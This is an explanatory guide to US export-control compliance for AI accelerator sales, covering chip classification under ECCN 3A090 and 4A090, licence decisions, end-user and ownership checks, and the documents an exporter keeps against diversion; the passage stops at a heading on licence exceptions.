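# Export-compliance records for AI chip sales: end-user statements, ownership checks and reseller contracts

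## What the exporter must be able to show, and who is in the sales chain

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software and technology out of a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control dual-use products, those with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the EAR has restricted exports of AI accelerators, the chips that perform the intensive calculations needed to train and run AI models, and of servers that contain them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs).

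A company that exports AI chips keeps a file on each sale, which should hold evidence of what the product is, what authority allows the shipment, who will use the hardware, who owns that user and what any resellers have promised. These records are meant to guard against diversion, in which a sale looks lawful but the goods then go to a user or place that the rules forbid. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) links advanced chips to Chinese military decision-making, electronic warfare and weapons design. It also describes two ways around the controls: shipping chips through third countries and using chips in data centres abroad.

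### How US law reaches a chip

Whether a shipment needs a BIS licence depends on the item, the destination, the parties and the end use, according to an overview of BIS licensing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. A change in any of these can create a licence requirement.

The exporter starts by classifying the item. Every product on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which controls apply. Codes 3A090 and 4A090 cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Related entries ending in ".z" cover products, including many servers, whose main classification is elsewhere on the list. All of these products are usually called "advanced computing items". Whether a chip is one of them depends largely on its speed.

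BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules name Macau alongside the group. A sale to a country outside that group can still need a licence because of the buyer. The buyer may be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements, or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate group, may be headquartered in China. Even if the buyer is unlisted and has no Chinese owner, the sale can need a licence because of the end use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or, under a control only weeks old, renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

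US export controls also cover some goods made abroad. They would have little effect on AI chips otherwise, because Nvidia, the largest designer, is a US company, but a Taiwanese manufacturer fabricates its main products and firms in several countries build servers around them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction covers goods of US origin and anything exported from the United States. It also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimum share of US content (generally 25%, or 10% where the destination is under sanctions) and certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment.

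The direct-product rule has the longest reach. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that it can cover an item made entirely outside the United States, with no US parts, that never passes through US territory. A US design, US design software or a US-designed machine in the factory is enough. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a chip covered by the rule stays covered after it is built into a foreign-made board or server. So a server assembled in Malaysia around a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence to cross a border.

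### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 BIS created the ECCNs for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and restricted their export to China. A year later BIS (2023) extended the licence requirement to more countries, added a test based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and published five new red flags, BIS's term for facts suggesting that a sale may be headed for a forbidden user, use or place. January 2025 brought two rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with chip factories and packagers, while BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up licensing for the whole world. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and issued its guidance on diversion. On 19 November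 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Remote Access Rule, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. (Its text has "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where older rules have "AI", because an executive order changed the term.)

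### From the chip designer to the tenant

A chip designer produces the design, a foundry fabricates the chip, and a packaging company (an OSAT in BIS documents, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test") turns the silicon into a finished, tested part. A server maker mounts several of these parts in one machine. Distributors buy the machines in quantity and sell them, sometimes through a further reseller, to a data-centre operator, which installs them. Some operators use the hardware themselves, while others rent it to tenants who use it over a network, a business BIS calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Many chains are shorter because a big cloud company can buy directly from the server maker.

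The people at each step know different things. The designer knows how fast the chip is. A second article on the Remote Access Rule in the National Law Review (2026) notes that total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of speed, comes from the manufacturer's own performance claims. The foundry and the packager know whose design they are making, which matters legally because they must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The server maker knows the configuration, the serial numbers and its own buyer. A distributor knows who has ordered from it, and the operator knows its power supply, its cooling and its tenants.

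A tenant may be the only party that knows whose AI model it is training. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the Remote Access Rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, BIS's data-centre control extends to a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

The exporter is near the top of the sales chain, but most of the facts it has to collect are about parties at the bottom, several contracts away. Until recently, a careful seller perhaps needed to check only its customer's identity and plans. Under a reading published in the National Law Review, a seller to a foreign data centre must now also know its customer's customers.

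Compliance duties also continue after the hardware leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "re-export", and changing its end use or end user within one country is a "transfer (in-country)". Either can require a BIS licence, even when every company involved is foreign. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes obligations on suppliers of chips and servers and on companies that hold them after export, such as data-centre operators. The paper also questions whether the rule's legal basis is secure. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have widened its powers. This history could matter in a court challenge, but for now the rule is in force and exporters have to keep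 records that comply with it.

### An invented sale, and the legal roles in it

In a hypothetical example, a US server maker sells 128 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (1,024 GPUs in all), to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor resells them to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, which will install them in its own building and rent out computing time on them.

Chips could plausibly reach China through Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all entered the usual lists of the top ten AI chip importers as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review. But many data centres in these countries are ordinary businesses, so a shipment there does not by itself show where the chips, or the computing time they provide, will end up.

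The EAR gives each party to a sale a legal role, and BIS advises suppliers to record which role each customer plays.

| Role | Meaning under the EAR | In the invented sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The party in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of the goods abroad | The server maker |
| Purchaser | The party abroad that has agreed to buy the goods for delivery to the ultimate consignee | The Singapore distributor |
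| Intermediate consignee | An agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that helps to get the goods to the ultimate consignee | Any freight forwarder that handles the servers on the way |
| Ultimate consignee | The principal party abroad that finally receives the goods | The Malaysian operator |
| End user | The party abroad that finally uses the goods | The Malaysian operator, which runs the servers |

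An intermediate consignee acts as an agent for someone else. This distributor buys and sells for itself, so it is not an intermediate consignee, even though it stands between the exporter and the customer. If it were buying for stock, with no customer in view, it could be the ultimate consignee of the first export, and its later sale to Malaysia would be a separate re-export needing its own authority. This is presumably why BIS suggests asking a customer whether it will use the goods, hold them in stock or resell them, and to whom.

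The opposite mistake is more worrying. If the papers name a freight forwarder, a mail centre or a bank as the ultimate consignee of a large order of AI servers, BIS treats that as a red flag because such businesses have no evident need for the hardware. Someone else will probably receive it, and that party is not yet named in the file.

The table leaves out the tenants, who receive no goods and so fit none of the traditional roles. The preamble to the Remote Access Rule partly fills this gap. Holland & Knight report that it describes a company that takes more than half of a data centre's computing capacity as the data centre's primary "remote end user". BIS adds that a control dating from 2023 has always covered such arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Whoever is right about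 the past, a file on a new sale is incomplete if it covers the operator but not the tenants.

### What counts as knowledge

Several of these controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a fact, a term the EAR defines more broadly than ordinary speech does. It includes actual knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, and also awareness of a high probability that it is so or will happen. The government can prove that awareness with evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. MassPoint PLLC, a law firm, quotes this definition in a note on BIS guidance from October 2024, and the wording matches the text that BIS had proposed to revise twenty years earlier. The high-probability test entered the EAR in 1996, according to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog. US foreign-bribery law has had the same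 test since 1988, and prosecutors use it against companies that bribe through agents.

BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, a supplement to the EAR, gives the standard example of deliberate ignorance, in which a company instructs its sales staff to tell potential customers not to discuss the end use, the end user or the country of destination. BIS calls this self-blinding. In the invented sale, a sales manager would be doing this by asking the distributor to keep the names of the operator's tenants out of its emails. The server maker would then not know who the tenants were, but its ignorance would not protect it, because the instruction is evidence that somebody expected the names to be a problem.

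An exporter's knowledge can determine whether it needs a licence, as it does under the data-centre control. Even if the exporter has a licence or doesn't need one, General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, as BIS summarises it, forbids proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The Remote Access Rule makes it even harder for exporters to plead ignorance. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter had knowledge unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping. Missing customer information, previously one warning sign among many, is enough to stop the sale under this rule.

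### Why the file is both a duty and a defence

Civil liability for an unlicensed export is strict, so BIS can penalise a company that shipped without a required licence even if the company believed it did not need one. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under the statute that preceded the current one. A criminal conviction can bring a prison sentence, but prosecutors must show that the violation was wilful, which roughly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful and went ahead.

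Strict liability works differently, though, where the licence requirement itself depends on knowledge. If a company ships servers to China without a required licence because an engineer misread the chip's specifications, it has committed a violation, and its records can affect only the size of the penalty and the question of criminal intent. The situation is different if a company ships to a data centre in a country that doesn't itself trigger a licence requirement, and the operator turns out to be serving Chinese tenants on a large scale. The data-centre control required a licence only if the exporter had knowledge of that use. An exporter that asked proper questions, got credible answers and kept them may not have violated that control at all, so its records can determine whether there was an offence.

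According to BIS, the EAR requires parties to an export to obtain documentary evidence about the transaction and forbids them to misrepresent or conceal material facts in export documents. An exporter may rely on what its customer tells it, and repeat those statements in its own filings, until a red flag obliges it to verify them. For example, it can rely on a signed statement that the servers will stay in Malaysia if the rest of the file is consistent with it. But if the operator's website describes a travel agency, the exporter can't rely on the statement until it has found out why.

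An exporter's own records can also count against it, because an unanswered query is good evidence that somebody saw the problem and let the shipment go ahead. Similarly, according to the post on NYU's blog, a company's assurances to Congress that its compliance programme meets the legal requirements will backfire if investigators later find that it ignored a high probability of evasion. The exporter has to write down how it resolved the doubt, or call off the sale. For the reasons already given, destroying or avoiding awkward records doesn't solve the problem.

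### The documents in a complete file

The following list combines what the EAR requires with what BIS recommends, in roughly the order an exporter would gather the documents. No single regulation contains the whole list.

| Document | Question it answers | Who has the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Classification record | What is the product, and which controls apply to it? | Chip designer and server maker |
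| Licence decision, with the licence or the reason why none is necessary | What authority allows this shipment? | Exporter and BIS |
| Customer profile, with a copy of the business licence for a new customer | Who is each party, and what is its role? | Each party |
| Screening results | Does any party, or its address, match a government list of restricted parties? | Exporter, from public lists |
| End-user statement | Who will use the hardware, where and for what? | End user |
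| Ownership record | Who owns the buyer and the end user, and where are their ultimate parents' headquarters? | Buyer, end user and company registers |
| Data-centre attestation | May the end user operate at the site, and can the site power, cool and house the servers? | Data-centre operator |
| Evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers | Who rents the computing power, and who owns or controls those tenants? | Data-centre operator |
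| Notice to the recipient | Has the recipient been told that a later change of use may need BIS permission? | Exporter |
| Reseller contract | What has the reseller promised, and must its own buyers promise the same? | Exporter and reseller |
| Red-flag log | What looked wrong, and how did the exporter resolve it? | Exporter |
| Shipping and delivery records | Did the servers reach the address in the end-user statement? | Carriers, distributor and operator |
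| Permits from other governments | Has each country on the route allowed the movement? | Whoever moves the goods |

These documents differ in legal weight. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter that ships covered items to a foreign data centre without a licence must give the recipient the notice, and BIS expects the exporter to obtain and keep evidence of the data centre's customer checks, as the National Law Review explains. The business licence, the data-centre attestation and the reseller's promise to pass EAR duties on to its buyers come from the May 2025 guidance. BIS offered them as suggestions and told companies with working procedures that it did not mean to replace those procedures. An exporter can lawfully ignore a suggestion, though it may later struggle to explain why it never asked for the document. BIS can also make a suggestion binding by attaching conditions to a licence, including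 end-use statements, reports and record-keeping.

Other governments can require additional documents. Malaysia now requires a permit to move high-performance US AI chips, even when they are only passing through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

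## Classifying the hardware and documenting the result

An exporter classifies AI hardware by starting with the chip, then the board and server that hold it. Most of the figures come from the chip maker's datasheet, which lists the peak speed for each number format, the conditions for reaching that speed and sometimes the area of the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). The exporter uses these figures to calculate total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, then compares both with the thresholds in ECCN 3A090.

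### Calculating the two figures

AI workloads consist largely of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. TPP is twice the peak rate of these operations, in trillions a second, times the bit length of the numbers. The doubling matches chip makers' practice of counting the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so an exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length.

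The datasheet for the large-server version of Nvidia's H100 gives a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers, but that assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The EAR counts the speed without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the same value for the H100 and the H200, which has the same processor and more memory. The 16-bit speed is half as high, so it gives the same TPP. The 64-bit speed is only 67 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,288 and would place the chip below the main threshold of 4,800. The exporter therefore has to calculate the TPP for every format and use the highest result.

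Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are standard in advanced chips. Nvidia gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so the chip's TPP of 15,832 yields a performance density of about 19.4.

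The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, did not use density. BIS later learned that other chips, outside the original limits, were nearly as good for training AI models (BIS, 2025). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore replaced the old four-part test with two paragraphs, .a for the most powerful chips and .b for a tier below them. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets both conditions in any one row.

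| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

A note to the entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The exclusion doesn't cover gaming chips at or above 4,800, so Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card came under the controls. National Law Review (2026) lists no new thresholds among the Remote Access Rule's changes for chip designers, foundries and packagers.

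The H100 is so far above the threshold that small errors in its figures don't affect the result. Similar errors could change the result for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. The figures below for the H100 and the older A100 come from Nvidia, and those for the H20 come from press and analysts' reports.

| Chip | 16-bit speed without sparsity (trillions a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
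|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither paragraph |

The H20 falls outside the first row of 3A090.b because its TPP is 32 points below the threshold, and outside the second because its density is below 3.2. At 150 trillion operations a second instead of 148, its TPP would be 2,400 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b. Rounding on a datasheet could hide a difference that small. A maker might also build a slow chip on a large die to keep its density low, because switching off part of the circuitry lowers the TPP without changing the area.

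Classifying the H20 correctly was not enough to establish whether it needed an export licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the chip to China, citing the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company, without changing the ECCN.

### Why a server takes on the control of its chips

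ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting 3A090. Its paragraphs match: a server with a 3A090.a chip goes under 4A090.a, and one with a 3A090.b chip under 4A090.b. A single such chip is enough. The exporter doesn't add up the TPP of all the chips in the box, so eight chips that each fall below the thresholds don't bring a server under 4A090. (Adding up matters for the separate control on data centres.)

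Without this entry, a seller could avoid the control by mounting the chips before shipping them, and the buyer would get the same computing power. For the same reason, BIS has limited the *de minimis* rule, which exempts foreign-made products with little US content. According to National Law Review, a company can no longer rely on that rule for a foreign-made server containing a US-origin chip if it knows the server is going to a restricted data-centre use.

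Many servers, however, are not classified under 4A090, because they also encrypt data and the control list has separate entries for encryption hardware, chiefly 5A002 and 5A992. The 2022 rule covered them with a catch-all for any other listed item that reached the 3A090 or 4A090 performance levels. A server's ECCN might then reflect its encryption but not its AI chips. In 2023 BIS replaced the catch-all with ".z" paragraphs in nine ECCNs. A server that would otherwise be 5A992 becomes 5A992.z if it contains a chip meeting 3A090, so everyone further down the supply chain can see from the ECCN that they need to check the chip controls.

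In the invented sale, the H200 is a 3A090.a chip, and the server is either 4A090.a or a ".z" item, depending on its encryption. The server maker has to determine the server's classification before selling it, because the distributor in Singapore will probably copy whatever code it receives.

### The TSMC and Huawei case

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, which usually come from the company that wants the chip made or sold. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since September 2020. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's product.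 Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The case shows that a leading foundry could make advanced dies without knowing where they would be used. It does not prove that a false datasheet was the cause, because neither Sophgo nor TSMC seems to have published what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 and issued new rules for foundries the same week.

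In the background to those rules, BIS argues that foundries in general cannot check what designers tell them. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even with the file, the foundry may struggle to work out the chip's speed. It may also not know how the die is later packaged. A designer could order a die just small enough to avoid attention, then hire a packaging company to combine it with other parts into a product above the 3A090 limits. Under a red flag from 2023, foundries were to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory used beside AI chips, but BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds.

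### What foundries and packagers must presume

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that exports certain logic chips must presume that they are 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centres, whatever the customer says about their speed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the presumption applies to logic chips produced at the "16/14 nanometre node", a manufacturing generation about ten years old, and to more advanced ones. BIS chose the node as a test because the foundry knows it first-hand, and transistor count as the second test because the foundry and the packager can establish it together.

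Under the January 2025 rule, an attestation from the chip's designer, the foundry or the packager could overcome the presumption. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes the first two, and BIS describes the third. For attestations from the foundry or packager, the limit was 30 billion transistors in the finished package, with higher limits in later years for packages without HBM. An H100 has 80 billion. The transistor count is estimated by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre.

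| Who attests | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An approved or authorised designer states that the chip is below the 3A090.a thresholds | Still available |
| Foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and confirms the transistor count | Closed for designers tied to the countries described below |
| Packager | An approved packager confirms the transistor count | Closed for the same designers |

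"Approved" designers and packagers are companies that the US government has vetted and named in the EAR. The first lists had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, and 24 packagers, including TSMC. An "authorised" designer has not been through that vetting. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Groups A:1 and A:5, mostly US allies, and have no parent headquartered in Macau or Group D:5. It must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter, including product names, quantities sold and a vetting form. Questions on the form include whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

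Authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has a pending application for approval, and the status lasts 180 days from the application. A foundry relying on this status in early December 2026 should check now whether its customer has applied.

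Under the Remote Access Rule, the transistor-count routes are closed to a designer if it is located in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. (D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national-security and missile-technology concerns.) National Law Review notes that location and parentage are separate tests, so a foundry must screen customers for both. A Chinese-owned designer can be neither approved nor authorised, so it can't use any of the three attestations. Holland & Knight add that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

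The same rule requires a licence for a 3A090.a chip made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, whatever the chip's destination. This probably resolves a doubt about the 2025 presumption, whose worldwide reach depended partly on the AI Diffusion Rule. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether foundries could export unpackaged dies to designers without approval. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS in August 2026 to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

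The new limits may affect many chips that have nothing to do with AI training. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back some shipments while it checked compliance. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that designers outside China were also affected, but notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause. Nikkei's unnamed source said the rule covered processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. That may overstate its reach, since the legal text, as The Vanguard USA describes it, includes a transistor-count condition that could exempt small chips. Until BIS clarifies the point, a foundry has good reason to hold a doubtful shipment.

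### Who records the classification, and who can rely on it

In the invented sale, others have already dealt with the presumption for the server maker, since Nvidia is an approved designer and its H200 is openly a 3A090.a chip. The server maker needs a record that shows how it chose the classification code for its own product. Three kinds of document can provide this record, and a good file often has more than one.

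| Document | What it should contain | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's classification letter or product matrix | Exact part number, ECCN with its paragraph, TPP, date, and the name and position of the person responsible | When the product or the ECCN text changes |
| The exporter's technical memo | All of the above for the configuration being shipped, with the datasheet, the calculation, the version of the rules applied and a signature | At the same points, and whenever the exporter changes the configuration |
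| A formal BIS classification | BIS's decision and its date, kept with the application, part number and specifications on which BIS relied | When the product no longer matches the application, or the ECCN text changes |

The maker's letter is the cheapest option, and the maker normally knows the figures best. The EAR does not prescribe a format, so letters vary. A product matrix is a spreadsheet or web page that lists codes for a whole catalogue. It often has no signatory, and the maker can change it without notice. A reseller should save a dated copy and ask for a signed letter if the matrix leaves out the paragraph or the TPP.

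A reseller can reasonably rely on such a letter for unmodified goods if nothing contradicts it. But whoever exports the goods is still responsible for classifying them correctly, so an exporter who relies on a mistaken letter is less to blame but has still committed a violation. The reseller can protect itself by checking the letter with a short calculation from the datasheet. If a letter gives no 3A090 or ".z" code for a server full of H200s, this check will reveal the mistake in ten minutes, and a reseller that ignored the mismatch could hardly claim that it relied on the letter in good faith.

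An exporter's own memo is most useful when the exporter has changed the product. Nvidia's letter covers the H200 but can't cover a server that another company built around it. The memo for the 128 servers would give the server's part number, list its eight H200s, show the performance calculation for each chip (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), and explain the choice between 4A090.a and a ".z" entry. An engineer should sign for the figures and a compliance officer for the classification code. For a chip like the H20, the memo also needs the die area, the unrounded speed and the source of each.

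An exporter can instead ask BIS for a formal classification through the agency's online filing system, proposing a code and attaching the technical specifications. BIS's answer carries more weight than a private opinion, but it covers only the product described in the request and doesn't settle whether a particular sale needs a licence. A request would add little for an H200, because the chip has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a. It is more useful for a chip close to a threshold, or where people could disagree about whether the maker marketed it for data centres.

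None of these documents is normally based on a test of the chip's speed. For exports to China, however, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made case-by-case licences possible for chips of the H200's class, requires independent testing in the United States to confirm the performance figures.

### How errors come to light

Classification letters rarely carry an expiry date, but they can become outdated when BIS amends the entry. Nvidia's A800 was an A100 with slower links to other chips, which kept it outside the 2022 version of 3A090. The 2023 version dropped the link-speed test, so the A800, which has the same TPP as the A100, came under 3A090.a. A correct letter signed by the maker in early 2023 would have become wrong before the end of the year. BIS has since amended the entry or its notes in December 2024, January and February 2025,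 and April and November 2026. An exporter should check its file against each amendment and record the date of the check, although not every amendment changes a given product's code.

Another error occurs when one name covers several products. "H100" can mean the version for large servers, with a TPP of 15,832, or a plug-in card with a TPP of about 12,100. Both are 3A090.a, so using the wrong figure won't change the code, but it will distort any report or data-centre calculation that uses TPP. Server model numbers are riskier because a maker may sell the same chassis with ordinary processors only or with eight AI accelerators, and list the uncontrolled version's ECCN on the product page. A distributor that copies this code for the accelerated version has misclassified the whole order. Comparing the letter with the bill of materials, which lists the parts installed, would catch the mistake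 before shipment; otherwise it may be found only when a customs officer or auditor opens a server.

The easiest mistake is to leave the paragraph out of the classification code. A bare "3A090" on an invoice could refer to a top-tier AI chip (.a), a slower one (.b) or a stack of high-bandwidth memory (.c), which BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought under control. The difference matters legally because, for instance, the new data-centre control covers .a and .b but not .c. Writing "5A992" without ".z" is worse, because the code looks complete but gives no sign that AI chips are involved. Some of the monthly reports BIS now requires must include the paragraph, so an exporter that has worked with bare codes may discover the gap only after the goods have left. It should get the full code from the maker before deciding whether the shipment needs a licence.

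## Deciding whether a licence is needed and citing the authority for the shipment

Once the exporter has the full classification code, it can work out whether the shipment needs a BIS licence. It checks the destination, then where the user and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, then the lists of restricted parties, then the end use. It looks for a licence exception last, because the exceptions available depend on which requirement applies. The exporter continues through the checks even after finding one reason for a licence, because there may be others. A Malaysian buyer with a Chinese parent, for example, needs a licence because of both the destination and the parent's headquarters, and BIS reviews the second ground far more severely.

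For each step, the exporter should record the answer, the EAR paragraph that supports it and the date. Several of these rules changed during 2026, so an undated answer would be hard to defend later.

### Destination

Section 742.6 of the EAR sets out the licence requirement based on destination. Before November 2026 it covered the roughly 40 countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an article on Legal 500, a site that republishes law firms' work. The Remote Access Rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The requirement covers shipments "to or within" these five countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so a Malaysian company that sells its servers to another Malaysian company may need a US licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries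 after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

BIS decides applications for these five countries case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors depend on the recipient's government, so an operator can do little about them even with excellent records.

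Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026 may proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days (by 19 December), according to WilmerHale. An exporter relying on this needs a transport document proving that the servers had left by the publication date.

The five-country licence requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports under § 743.10.

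In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group for close US partners, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Leaving D:4 might have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept one specifically for the UAE. Most shipments there still need a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. The requirement doesn't apply if the ultimate consignee and every end user are listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR as approved to receive the hardware without a licence. Even then, the controls on particular end uses and end users still apply, including the new one on data centres, according to Legal 500.

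### Headquarters of the user and its parent

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for shipments to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company itself is. This is meant to stop a Chinese group from avoiding the requirement by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. Servers for the group's German subsidiary need a licence even if the same servers for a German-owned company do not.

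The headquarters requirement began as an end-user control in § 744.23(a)(3). In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering ".a" items, the most powerful ones, to § 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS later announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that it had not. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the announcement did not cover it. BIS did allow genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing hardware they already had "until further notice".

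The May guidance cites § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), but Holland & Knight, writing after the November rule, cite § 744.23(a)(3) again. An exporter that based its decision form on the May guidance should check the paragraph number, although the result is the same.

The control also covers hardware bought "for" such a company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads this to mean that a licence is needed if a Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, even if the servers go to an unrelated data centre in a third country. BIS tells companies that previously read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) questions whether operators can still rent "bare-metal" servers (whole physical machines used by one tenant) to Chinese customers.

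Tracing the ultimate parent can take much longer than checking the destination, but the exporter can't skip it. BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which means it will normally refuse the licence.

### Listed parties and end use

The exporter then checks every party it knows of, including the purchaser, the freight forwarder and any tenants named in the file, against the government's lists. A match on the Entity List can create a licence requirement in any country. These lists change often. On 23 November 2026, for example, exports of certain goods to more companies began to need extra licences, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026), a digest of federal notices. The exporter should screen the parties when it accepts the order and again just before shipment, because a search run even a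 few weeks before such a change could miss the new companies.

Licence requirements can also change during a long delivery schedule. The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, the second half of an order could need a licence even though the buyer passed screening in December.

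The end-use check covers the controls in part 744 of the EAR on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, on military and military-intelligence uses, and on data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. Anyone completing the decision form should also ask the legal department whether BIS has imposed a licence requirement on the company by letter, because such a letter won't appear in the published rules.

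### Licence exceptions

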